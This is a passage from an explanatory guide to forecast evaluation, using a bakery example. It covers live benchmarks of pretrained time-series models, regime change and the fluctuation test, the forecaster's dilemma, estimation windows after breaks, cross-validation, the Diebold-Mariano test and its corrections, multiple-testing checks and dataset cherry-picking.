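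TS-Arena's first published results, however, come from a replay of 2025 on 186 electricity series rather than from registered forecasts. The replay included each model only from its release date. Chronos-2 had the highest rating, 1,289 on a chess-style scale, and the seasonal naive forecast had 922. By the usual chess formula, Chronos-2 would beat the seasonal naive forecast in about nine rounds out of ten. VisionTS++, another pretrained model, rated below the seasonal naive forecast, although the margin was within the uncertainty. Newer versions of Moirai and TimesFM again rated above older ones, and here leakage can't be the reason. The replay did not include ARIMA, ETS or Theta either.

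*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), a live test, does include them. In it, models forecast hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of events such as new stars and code changes for 400 popular projects on GitHub, the software-sharing site. The table gives results up to 12 February 2026. The errors are medians divided by the error of always forecasting zero, so a value above 1 is worse than that forecast. The quantile loss is an average over nine levels. Ranks are averages among the 11 methods in the published table.

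| Method | Absolute error | Quantile loss | Rank, absolute error | Rank, quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| TiRex | 0.76 | 2.27 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 2.34 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 2.95 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Theta | 1.52 | 2.49 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Automatic ETS | 2.80 | 2.23 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.16 | 2.26 | 7.8 | 5.8 |

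The pretrained models ranked above every statistical method on both measures. ARIMA's absolute error was more than three times that of forecasting zero. This suggests that many of the series are mostly zeros, in which case absolute error favours a forecast of zero, as it did for the cake. ARIMA's median quantile loss was about the same as those of TiRex and Chronos-2, and only TimesFM did much better. These results also cover very little time, because the hourly forecasts began on 8 February and so had at most four origins.

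The main drawback of live testing is that it is slow. The shop would need a year to collect 52 weekly origins, and by then it would probably be considering a newer model.

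## Regime change and what a past score says about the future

A walk-forward test with no leakage can still give a poor estimate of next year's error, because it measures how a model did on past dates and the process behind the data may have changed since. A lasting change of this kind is a *regime change*. One example is a rival bakery opening across the street and taking a third of the shop's customers. A snowstorm that closes the shop for a day doesn't count, because sales soon return to normal.

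### An average over the regimes in the test period

The walk-forward score is an average over origins, so it weights each regime by the share of origins that happened to fall in it. Suppose the baseline's loss is 100 at every one of the shop's 52 origins. The learned model has a loss of 90 at the first 44. Then the rival opens, and the model's loss is 160 at the last 8. Its average is

$$\frac{44 \times 90 + 8 \times 160}{52} = 100.8$$

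On this figure the model and the baseline look about equally good, although they were not close at any origin. If the rival stays open, next month's loss is likely to be nearer 160, and the shop should use the baseline until the model has adapted. If the cause was eight weeks of roadworks that have now ended, the best guess for next month's loss is 90. The result also depends on where the test period stops. If the rival had opened a week later, the average would have been 99.4, and the model would have slightly beaten the baseline.

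The test has 52 origins but only one regime change, so it provides only one observation of how the model performs when the regime changes. Adding the shop's other 999 products would hardly help, because the same rival affected them all.

A longer test period covers more regimes, though some of them may be out of date. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, criticize the many papers in their field that test on four weeks, one from each season. They use two years and recommend at least one, partly because rare conditions, such as several power plants closing for maintenance at once, can have a very large effect on prices.

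The analyst can also divide the test period into blocks before seeing any results and report the loss for each. With four blocks of 13 origins, the model's losses would be 90, 90, 90 and 133, making the rise in the last block easy to see.

Averages have hidden such changes in real forecasts. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examines predictions of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test for systematic error did not detect any in either set of forecasts over the whole period (p = 0.81 and 0.80), because the early errors cancelled the later ones. When Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows, it detected systematic error in both.

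Checking whether a model's parameters have changed is a poor substitute for tracking its errors. Suppose a shop sells 3 more cold drinks for each extra degree of temperature, but its sales model ignores temperature. All other influences on sales have a variance of 100. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the model's mean squared error is 100 + 3² × 2² = 136. In a summer when the standard deviation is 5 degrees, the error rises to 325, although the effect of temperature is the same. If the effect then doubles to 6 drinks per degree while the standard deviation falls to 1 degree, the error is 136 again. Rossi uses algebraic examples like these to show that parameter changes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

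In financial markets, a forecasting method's good score can contribute to its later failure. Rossi cites the economist Allan Timmermann's argument that other forecasters quickly adopt a successful method, and their trading then removes the pattern it relied on. One study she cites found that some trading rules stopped working shortly after they were published.

### The fluctuation test

The analyst could plot the difference in loss between the model and the baseline at each origin, smoothed over a window of neighbouring origins. But some stretch of any noisy plot will look dramatic, so the analyst needs a way to tell a real change from luck. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the *fluctuation test* for this purpose. For a window of $m$ origins centred on origin $t$, it computes

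$$F_t = \frac{\bar{d}_t}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{d}_t$ is the average loss differential in the window (the model's loss minus the baseline's) and $\hat{\sigma}$ is an estimate of the differential's standard deviation. The window then slides along the test period, and the test compares the largest absolute value of $F_t$ with a critical value. This critical value is higher than in an ordinary test, because the largest of many statistics will often be high by chance.

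In the shop's example, the differential is −10 at 44 origins and +60 at 8. Suppose these are averages around which the weekly values vary, and that the standard deviation over the whole test is 30. With a window of 16 origins, the calculation gives:

| Origins | Average differential | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | −10 | −1.3 |
| Last 16 | +25 | +3.3 |
| All 52 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

For a window of about 30 percent of the test period, the critical value at the 5 percent level is about 3. The statistic for the last window exceeds it, while the whole-period average is far below it. However, this calculation ignores the overlap between the shop's 28-day forecasts. Allowing for the overlap would raise $\hat{\sigma}$ and could bring the last window's statistic below 3, so with only 52 weekly origins the plot may be more useful than the test result.

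Rossi applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate, starting in 1973. One model predicts the rate from the difference between British and American interest rates, and the other is a random walk. Over the whole period, the interest-rate model's squared error is 1.6 percent higher, a difference that is not significant under ordinary tests. Under the fluctuation test, the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. A researcher who had tested only on the mid-1980s would have recommended a model that then stopped beating the random walk.

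With a short window, the test can locate a brief change but is noisy, while a long window blurs the change. Krueger's *Fluctuation Test* documents an R function that plots the statistic against its critical value, with windows of 10 to 90 percent of the test period. For one large and sudden switch, Giacomini and Rossi propose a one-time reversal test, which tries every possible switching date and can estimate when the switch happened. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard structural-break tests to the loss differential instead.

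*Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, by Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, shows that the usual significance test of the average loss becomes too conservative when relative accuracy changes over time.

### Scoring only the crises

Scoring models only on the dates of a crash or a sudden jump in demand favours the wrong forecasters. For example, the cake sells 10 on 40 percent of days and none on the rest, and nothing shows in advance which days will have sales. Over all days, a forecast of 4, the mean, has a lower squared error than a forecast of 10. But on the days when the cake sold, the forecast of 10 is perfect and the forecast of 4 is always 6 too low.

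Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise. The predictable part accounts for a third of the variance. The ideal forecast equals the predictable part, and the "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to it every time, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. These are the mean squared errors:

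| Forecast | All outcomes | Largest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has about ten times the ideal forecast's error overall, but the smallest error on the extreme outcomes, because the largest outcomes are mostly those with strongly positive noise. No honest forecast can include that noise, so choosing cases by their outcome makes every honest forecast look too low. Lerch and colleagues find that the effect is worst when the outcome is hard to predict. When the predictable part dominates, the ideal forecast also has the smallest error on the extremes.

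Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the same problem in a supermarket. A manager who looks only at the products that sold best yesterday will find that the system underestimated most of them, even if every forecast was as good as possible. If the manager looks only at products that sold nothing, every forecast above zero will have been too high.

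Tichy solves this by grouping cases by forecast instead. The shop could take all the days when the model predicted between 45 and 55 loaves and check whether average sales were close to 50. More generally, the analyst can select dates using anything known at the origin, such as a public holiday or a week of unusually volatile sales, without rewarding exaggerated forecasts.

Probabilistic forecasts can be scored on every date with the emphasis on extremes. A *threshold-weighted* score (lower is better) compares each day's forecast probability of exceeding each high level with what happened. False alarms on quiet days worsen the score of a forecaster who always predicts a rush. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the ideal forecast scores 0.018, the long-run distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

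For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't compare models only on the eight weeks after the rival opened, when a model that always predicts collapsing sales would win. Those weeks are worth examining to understand what went wrong, but the choice of model should also count the 44 weeks when predicting a collapse would have been badly wrong.

### How much history to use after a break

After a regime change, training on old data biases the model towards conditions that no longer hold, but there may be too little new data to estimate anything well. The trade-off is easiest to see when the forecast is the average of past sales and their level has shifted once. Rossi's review cites the view that shifts in level damage forecasts more than other kinds of change do.

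Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ and the shift be $\delta$ standard deviations of the noise. The analyst averages $v_1$ observations from before the shift and $v_2$ from after it. The old observations make up a share $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$ of the average, so they bias it by that share of the shift. Averaging $v_1+v_2$ observations also leaves an estimation variance of $\sigma^2/(v_1+v_2)$. The expected squared error of the next forecast, divided by $\sigma^2$, is therefore

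$$1 + \delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{v_1+v_2}$$

The 1 is the next day's own noise, which no forecast can remove. The other two terms are the cost of the chosen window. With 700 observations before the shift and 28 after, the costs are:

| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Full history | Post-break data only | Best single window | Old observations in the best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
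| 1 | 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 700 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 loaves and sales rise by 10 loaves, the typical error is 13.9 loaves with the full history and 10.2 with only the post-break data. If sales rise by only 1 loaf, the full history is slightly better. The two choices are equally good when $\delta^2 = 1/v_1 + 1/v_2$, which here is a shift of 0.19 standard deviations.

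Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the best window for regression models. For this simple average, when the noise is equally large before and after the break, observations from before the break should make up a share $1/(2v_2\delta^2)$ of the window. For a shift of 0.2 the share is 45 percent. If the formula gives a larger share than the available history can supply, the analyst should use all of that history. Old data are more useful when the shift is small, when few observations have arrived since the break, and when the noise grew at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

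The formula needs the date and size of the break, which the analyst has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared practical methods in 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break. The predicted series depended on its own last value and on one other variable. The table shows squared errors for samples of 100 observations, relative to training on the whole history:

| What changed | Estimate the break date, drop older data | Pick the window with the lowest recent error | Average forecasts from all windows |
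|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Dependence on the last value fell from 0.9 to 0.7, halfway through | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The same change, three-quarters of the way through | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of the noise rose from 1 to 4, halfway through | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

All three methods did little harm when nothing changed and helped a lot after a break in the relationship. Picking the window by recent error did worse after a late break because the method reserved the last 25 observations for comparing windows and required at least 10 for training. No candidate window could therefore start after observation 65, and the break came at observation 75. The shop would have the same problem if it tuned the window length on the 112 days before each origin and the rival had opened a month ago.

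Using the optimal formula with estimated break dates and sizes usually did slightly worse than dropping the data before the estimated break, because the estimates were too poor. For a small break at observation 25, the average estimated date was observation 16.

Newer work on choosing windows from the data reports a similar trade-off. In simulations of models that summarise many economic series in a few factors, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) finds that the selected window gives errors close to those from the full sample when nothing changes. After a sudden or gradual change, it could lower the error by at least 28 percent. But *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no way of choosing a window seems fully satisfactory. It notes that short windows did badly in the 2008 financial crisis because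 they contained no earlier turbulence. Old regimes can return, and a model fitted only to recent data then has to learn them again.

A plain average is an extreme case because it adapts slowly. A learned model that takes recent sales as inputs, or an ARIMA model with differencing, adjusts to a new sales level even before retraining. The trade-off still applies to everything the model learned in training, such as how much a discount raises sales.

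### Averaging over several windows

The analyst can also train the same model on several windows and average the forecasts. In the example with 700 old and 28 new observations, averaging the full-history and post-break forecasts gives each new observation 27 times the weight of an old one. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the excess squared error is 0.019, compared with 0.028 for the best single window. A single window weights all its observations equally, so it can't keep the old data and still favour the new, as the combination does. The combination is close to the theoretical optimum, since *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* reports that the best weights after a sudden break are constant within each regime and different between them.

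Averaging reduces the risk of choosing wrongly which data to use, but it does worse than the better choice when that choice is clear. For a shift of one standard deviation, the combination's penalty is 0.24, compared with 0.93 for the full history and 0.036 for the post-break data.

Forecasters of electricity prices often combine windows in this way. Lago and colleagues use a linear model with up to 247 inputs for each hour of the next day, fitted with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Each day they refit it separately on the latest 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years of data, and average the four forecasts. They cite two earlier studies in which combining a few short windows with a few long ones significantly beat the best single window, even though the researchers had picked that window with hindsight. Those studies used smaller models, and Lago and colleagues note that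 nobody had yet shown the same gain for models as large as theirs.

The shop could average the forecasts of a model trained on the latest year and one trained on the whole history, which would double the number of fits.

### Which tests best predict future error

An analyst can check a testing method by using it to estimate a model's error from the first part of a series, then comparing that estimate with the model's error on the rest. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, did this for 11 testing methods on 62 real series, including water use, air quality, electricity and share prices. They used each method to estimate the one-step error of a rule-based learning model from the first 70 percent of each series, then retrained the model on all of that data and measured its error on the last 30 percent.

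*Repeated holdout* was the most accurate method on average. It picks 10 random origins, trains on the 60 percent of the data before each one and tests on the next 10 percent. Methods that kept the data in time order, as this one does, tended to overestimate future error, while all the k-fold cross-validation variants tended to underestimate it.

The results depended on whether the series was *stationary*, meaning that its mean, variance and correlation with its own past stay the same over time. On the 31 stationary series, ordinary shuffled k-fold had the best average rank and repeated holdout came second. On the 31 non-stationary series, repeated holdout and a single split in time order ranked best, while k-fold was among the worst. The study reports average ranks, which don't show how large the differences were.

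K-fold is too optimistic on changing series because the random folds put data from both sides of every change into the training set. If a rival opens on day 900 and sales fall, a fold that tests day 905 trains on days 904 and 906, which already show the lower sales. The score therefore measures forecasts by a model that has trained on every regime in the data, whereas in real use the model has no examples of the next regime when it begins.

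Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) worked out when ordinary k-fold is valid for models that predict a series only from its own past values. The series must be stationary and the model correctly specified, so that its errors are uncorrelated. If the model includes all the past values that matter, its error on day 500 is noise that training on day 501 can't help predict. A model that leaves out the weekly pattern violates this condition because its errors are correlated from week to week. In their simulations of short stationary series, k-fold estimated the error more accurately than a single split in time order.

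Cerqueira and colleagues repeated those simulations and also found that k-fold beat the single split. They included walk-forward tests that cut the series into 10 blocks and train on all the blocks before the one being tested. These tests ranked best on one of the three simulated processes and worst on another. On the real series, they did worse than repeated holdout. One likely reason is that the first walk-forward test trains on only a tenth of the data. The shop's test avoids this because its smallest training set covers 65 percent of the series.

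Choosing between models is easier than estimating a model's error, because errors in the estimates often affect all the candidates equally. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) compared 10 testing methods for picking the best of 50 learned models on each of 3,111 series. The methods found the best model 7 to 10 percent of the time, against 2 percent for a random choice. The chosen model's error was typically only 0.28 to 0.58 percent above the best model's, and the single split was the worst method. Shuffled k-fold was only 0.04 percentage points behind the best methods, although the later version of the earlier study, which used 174 series, found it the worst way to estimate error.

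On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the typical loss in accuracy rose to between 1.2 and 2.3 percent. The losses may also have been small because the candidates were similar, since all 50 were learned models that used the same past values. Choosing between a neural network and ARIMA, which can react very differently to a regime change, could lead to a larger loss.

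## Deciding whether a difference in error is real

The model with the lowest average error in a walk-forward test may be the best one, or it may have come first by chance. Suppose that over the shop's 52 origins the neural network has a mean absolute error of 5.0 loaves and ARIMA has 5.5. The shop has to decide whether a difference of half a loaf is enough evidence to switch.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

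Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the standard test. It uses the loss differential, which here is the network's average absolute error over the 28 days after an origin minus ARIMA's. The effect of a snowstorm that raises both models' errors mostly cancels out of the differential, so comparing the models origin by origin gives a clearer answer than comparing two separate averages. The test measures how surprising the observed average differential would be if the true average were zero.

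Suppose the shop's 52 differentials average −0.5 loaves, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If they were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.5/√52, or 0.21 loaves, and the average would be 2.4 standard errors from zero. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 2 percent of tests, so most analysts would call the result significant.

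The differentials are not independent, because the shop's weekly forecasts overlap. Suppose each day's differential is unrelated to the next day's and is the same whichever origin the forecasts came from. The correlation between two origins is then the share of days they have in common, which is 0.75 at one week apart, 0.5 at two, 0.25 at three, and zero from four weeks on. The variance of the average becomes

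$$\frac{1.5^2}{52}\,\bigl(1 + 2\,(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)\bigr) = 4 \times \frac{1.5^2}{52}$$

The standard error doubles to 0.42 loaves, and the t-value falls from 2.4 to 1.2. The 52 overlapping origins provide about as much evidence as 13 independent ones. Forecasting every day would not help, because the variance would be 28 times the uncorrected figure, so the 358 daily origins would again provide about as much evidence as 13 independent ones.

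In practice the analyst estimates the correlations from the data. With $n$ origins and a horizon that spans $k$ origin spacings, the statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\omega}/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \hat{\omega}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat{\gamma}_j$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average differential, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differentials, and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ origins apart. For the shop, $k$ is 4, since 28 days span four weekly spacings. Software often asks for "the horizon", and an analyst who enters 28 makes it estimate 27 covariances from 52 numbers.

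This variance estimate tends to be too low in short tests. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2k + k(k-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compare the result with Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. For the shop the factor is 0.93, which brings the t-value down to 1.1. The critical value at the 5 percent level is 2.0. A 95 percent interval for the network's advantage runs from 1.4 loaves better than ARIMA to 0.4 loaves worse.

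The correction depends on how many days the score covers. Starting from an uncorrected t-value of 2.4 each time, and with the same assumption about daily differentials, the results are:

| Days ahead in the score | Origins are worth | Corrected t-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 28 | 13 | 1.1 |

A t-value of 1.1 doesn't show that the models are equally good. If the network's true advantage is half a loaf, the shop would need about 280 weekly origins, or more than five years of them, for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The network is still the better guess on accuracy alone, but the evidence is too weak to justify paying much more for it.

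The test also assumes that the differentials keep the same mean, variance and correlations throughout, which a regime change violates. If errors come in calm and turbulent spells, as they do for share prices, the differentials stay correlated for longer than the forecasts overlap, so the sum needs more terms.

### Short tests with long horizons

The variance estimate can be negative when some of the estimated covariances are large and negative, and the statistic then can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often this happens. With a horizon of six steps, it happened in about 20 percent of tests with 16 forecasts and over 40 percent of tests with eight. With 64 forecasts it was rare. The shop could have this problem if it tested a single quarter.

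Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes any difference significant. In the simulations, a test that should have wrongly found a difference between equally good forecasts 10 percent of the time did so almost half the time in the worst cases. Treating a negative estimate as "not significant" gave fewer false positives but missed more real differences.

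For forecasts several steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone. It estimates the variance from how strongly the differentials move in slow cycles, because averaging over the test period removes fast variation but not slow. This estimate can't be negative. With 52 origins, the usual setting uses the three slowest cycles, which last 52, 26 and about 17 weeks. Three cycles give an imprecise estimate, so the critical value rises to 2.4. In the simulations, the false-positive rate stayed close to 10 percent, except in some tests with only eight forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead, the older test with the small-sample factor is better because it detects real differences more often.

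### Many series, few periods

An analyst with 1,000 products has 52,000 differentials, but they all come from the same 52 origins. Products share weather, holidays and customers. If the differentials of any two products at the same origin have a correlation of only 0.05, treating the products as independent makes the t-value about seven times too large. The simplest fix is to average the differentials over all products at each origin and run the test on the 52 averages.

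*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) uses 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth from ten institutions, but these cover only 32 target years. In the paper's illustrative model, errors for the same target year are generally dependent, and two errors are independent when the periods from forecast date to target date don't overlap.

Papers on learned forecasters often don't check whether a difference in error is real. Lago and colleagues report that studies of electricity prices seldom test for statistical significance. One neural-network study they reviewed used a single day as its test set. That day has 24 hourly prices, but in the usual European market one auction sets them all at once.

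### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, taking them as given. Most researchers use it to compare models, by generating artificial past forecasts from each. Diebold (2015) objects to this use, arguing that better tools exist for comparing models because holding back test data wastes information that a full-sample comparison would use. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that the test would have been far less successful if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because such data are scarce.

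Diebold's argument is strongest for small statistical models, where an information criterion such as the AIC can penalise extra parameters. Boosted trees and neural networks have no comparable penalty that analysts trust, so a test on later data remains the practical way to compare them. The objection still limits what the shop can conclude. The shop's test compares two sets of forecasts for one year, and doesn't establish that neural networks suit bread sales better than ARIMA does.

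Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, realistically assume that every model is wrong to some degree. They compare whole forecasting methods, meaning the model together with the way the analyst estimates it. A network that forecasts badly because it is too complex for the available data therefore counts as a bad method, even if it would be more accurate with unlimited data. This suits the shop, which will use the network as trained. Their approach can also test whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. If the network is reliably more accurate before public holidays and less accurate otherwise, the shop can switch between the two methods.

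The theory needs a rolling training window of fixed length, so the shop's expanding window falls outside it. A model fitted once and never refitted also falls outside the version that compares average losses. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* makes a deeper objection, that the hypothesis of equal accuracy given everything known at the origin can't hold under rolling estimation. Squared error shows why this hypothesis is so demanding. At the origin the two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ are already fixed, and if the expected outcome is $\mu$, the expected difference in loss is

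$$(f_1 - \mu)^2 - (f_2 - \mu)^2$$

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or $\mu$ lies exactly halfway between them. Two different methods would have to meet one of these conditions every week. The version that compares average losses over the whole test is much less strict and more useful for the shop.

### When one model contains the other

An ARIMA model with the right orders contains the naive forecast as a special case, with its coefficients set to zero. If the series is a random walk, the ARIMA model's estimates of those coefficients will still differ slightly from zero, which adds noise to its forecasts. *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* (Clark and West, 2004) shows that we should therefore expect the larger model to have a higher test error even when the two are equally good in theory. As a rough guide, estimating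 ten useless coefficients from 100 observations raises the squared error by about 10 percent.

*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2005) corrects for the noise that estimating extra terms adds to a larger model's forecasts. It subtracts the average squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. Suppose the naive forecast has a squared error of 100, the larger model has 102, and the average squared gap is 8. If the extra terms had no predictive value, the larger model's expected error would be 108, so 102 is better than expected. Subtracting the gap gives an adjusted error of 94, and the test checks whether the improvement from 100 to 94 is significant.

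Here the adjusted comparison favours the larger model although its forecasts were worse. Both results can be right, because the extra terms may carry real information that the model can't yet use, having too little data to estimate them. A researcher who wants to know whether a series is predictable at all should use the adjustment, but the shop has to use the forecasts as they are, so it should compare the unadjusted errors of 100 and 102.

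Without the adjustment, the ordinary test is biased towards the smaller model. According to a post in *DMARIANO*, a thread on the forum of the econometrics software company Estima, the test is conservative at short horizons, so a significant win for the larger model is good evidence that it is more accurate.

Two models can also overlap without either containing the other, as ARIMA and exponential smoothing with multiplicative seasonality do. If both reduce to the same forecast, the loss differential is always zero and the test statistic is zero divided by zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) avoids this by adding a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator.

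A model that loses may still be worth keeping as part of a combination. Suppose ARIMA has a mean squared error of 100, the network has 110, and the average product of their errors is 60. The best weight on the network is

$$\frac{100 - 60}{100 + 110 - 2 \times 60} = 0.44$$

and the combination has an error of 82, well below either model's. A *forecast encompassing* test checks whether that weight differs from zero. For a shop that can run both models, it may be more useful than a test of which one is better. The weight must come from data before the origin, as any other setting must.

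### When the t-value misleads

The Diebold-Mariano test relies on the average of many differentials being roughly normal. This assumption fails for forecasts of rare events, such as the stock level that demand should exceed on only 5 percent of days. Suppose daily sales are at most 60 loaves on 19 days out of 20 and 80 loaves on the other day. Model A always forecasts 60 for this level and model B always forecasts 70. On an ordinary day, A's quantile loss is 1 lower than B's. On a busy day it is 19 higher, so the two models tie over 20 days with one busy day.

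But 24 percent of four-week periods have no busy day. In those periods, A's error is lower by the same amount every day, so the differential has zero variance and the t-value is infinite.

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, measured the problem by simulating a narrow and a wide prediction interval with the same expected score. At the 99 percent level with 250 forecasts, the test wrongly favoured the narrow interval in 12.0 percent of samples with normal data and 18.6 percent with heavier-tailed data. The intended rate was 2.5 percent. The error rate was above 5 percent in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses (outcomes outside the narrow interval). The real sample size is therefore the number of misses, not the number of forecasts. The shop's 385 test days contain only about 19 days above a good 95 percent forecast.

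The small-sample factor and the Coroneo-Iacone test hardly helped, because both adjust the variance while the problem comes from the skewed distribution. A *bootstrap-t* test largely fixed it. It resamples the differentials many times, recomputes the statistic on each sample, and takes its critical values from the results. Its error rate was 6.4 percent in the case with about four expected misses and at most 3.6 percent in the others.

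The pattern also appears in real forecasts. Coelho compared models of daily losses on seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, at the 97.5 percent level. When the ordinary test significantly favoured the model that predicted smaller losses, the remaining days contradicted that result in 18.4 percent of cases, compared with 6.9 percent when the test favoured the more cautious model.

A very large t-value is also a reason for suspicion. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) used boosted trees trained on many individual series to forecast their total. Trees can't predict values far above those they trained on, so the forecasts were 96 to 100 percent too low. A corrected version cut the average error from 97.9 to 9.5 percent on the company data behind the study. Across three datasets, the Diebold-Mariano statistics for the correction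 ranged from 57 to 251 one step ahead and from 7 to 199 for recursive forecasts.

Those numbers are so large because the broken model was wrong by nearly the same percentage every time, so the differential has little variance. Islam and Mohammed use them only to check the size of the effect. They base their conclusion on the corrected model having a lower error at every origin, with 10 to 24 origins per dataset. The p-values they report for this result are also too small, because they are calculated as if each origin were an independent coin toss, but the origins overlap. The gap between the models is wide enough that this doesn't change the conclusion.

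### Trying many models

All of these tests assume that the analyst planned one comparison. Suppose instead that the analyst tries 20 configurations of the network, none of them better than ARIMA, and tests each at the 5 percent level. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

If 50 independent configurations are only as accurate as ARIMA, the chance that at least one passes a 5 percent significance test by luck is 92 percent. Configurations of the same network tend to make similar errors, which lowers this chance but keeps it above 5 percent. Picking the winner also inflates its apparent gain, as it does in tuning. With the shop's standard error of 0.42 loaves, the best of 20 such independent configurations would seem to beat ARIMA by about 0.8 loaves on average, more than the half-loaf difference the shop is trying to judge.

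The crudest correction divides the significance level by the number of attempts, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25 percent. That is too strict when the configurations are nearly copies of one another. White's *reality check* (2000) allows for their similarity:

1. For each configuration, compute the average gain over the baseline, and note the largest.
2. Subtract each configuration's average from its own gains, so that every configuration now has an average gain of zero.
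3. Draw a new set of origins at random, in blocks of several consecutive origins, using the same draw for all configurations. Record the largest average gain.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest gain is at least as big as the real one.

Drawing blocks preserves the correlation between neighbouring origins, and using the same draw for every configuration preserves the similarity between configurations. The analyst has to keep the losses of every configuration, including the abandoned ones. Including many very poor configurations can make the check too conservative, a problem that a later version by Hansen (2005) reduces. *Forecasting* also lists an extension to several horizons, which is useful because testing each of the 28 steps separately means running 28 tests.

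*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) estimates how unreliable the choice of a winner is. The shop could cut its last 48 origins into 12 blocks of four. There are 924 ways to pick six of the blocks. For each, the analyst finds the configuration with the lowest loss on those six and checks its rank on the other six. The probability of overfitting is the share of the 924 splits in which the winner ranks in the worse half of configurations on the other six. If the choice is pure luck, this share should be about 50 percent.

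A low figure shows only that the ranking of configurations is stable. Twenty configurations could keep the same order in every split and all have higher error than ARIMA. In many of the splits, the method also selects configurations on later blocks and tests them on earlier ones, so it can't replace the walk-forward score.

### Choosing the datasets

Selection can also happen after the models are fixed, when a researcher decides which datasets to report. If two models are equally good, and each is equally likely to win on each of ten datasets, the new model has an 83 percent chance of winning on at least four. A researcher who reports only four of those wins makes the new model appear to win on every dataset.

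Roque and colleagues (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, used real forecasters and benchmark datasets to measure how much the choice of datasets affects which method looks best. By picking four datasets, which they say is the number most studies report, they could make 46 percent of the methods look like the best one and 77 percent look like one of the top three. Recent deep-learning methods were more sensitive to the choice than classical ones. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent. The study shows how easily a researcher could mislead readers this way, but it doesn't measure how many do so on purpose. It can also happen out of habit, if researchers copy the datasets on which the last successful paper did well.

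The shop faces the same temptation when a supplier shows it results for five products. The shop should ask how many products the supplier tested and choose its own list of products before seeing any scores.

### A final period used once

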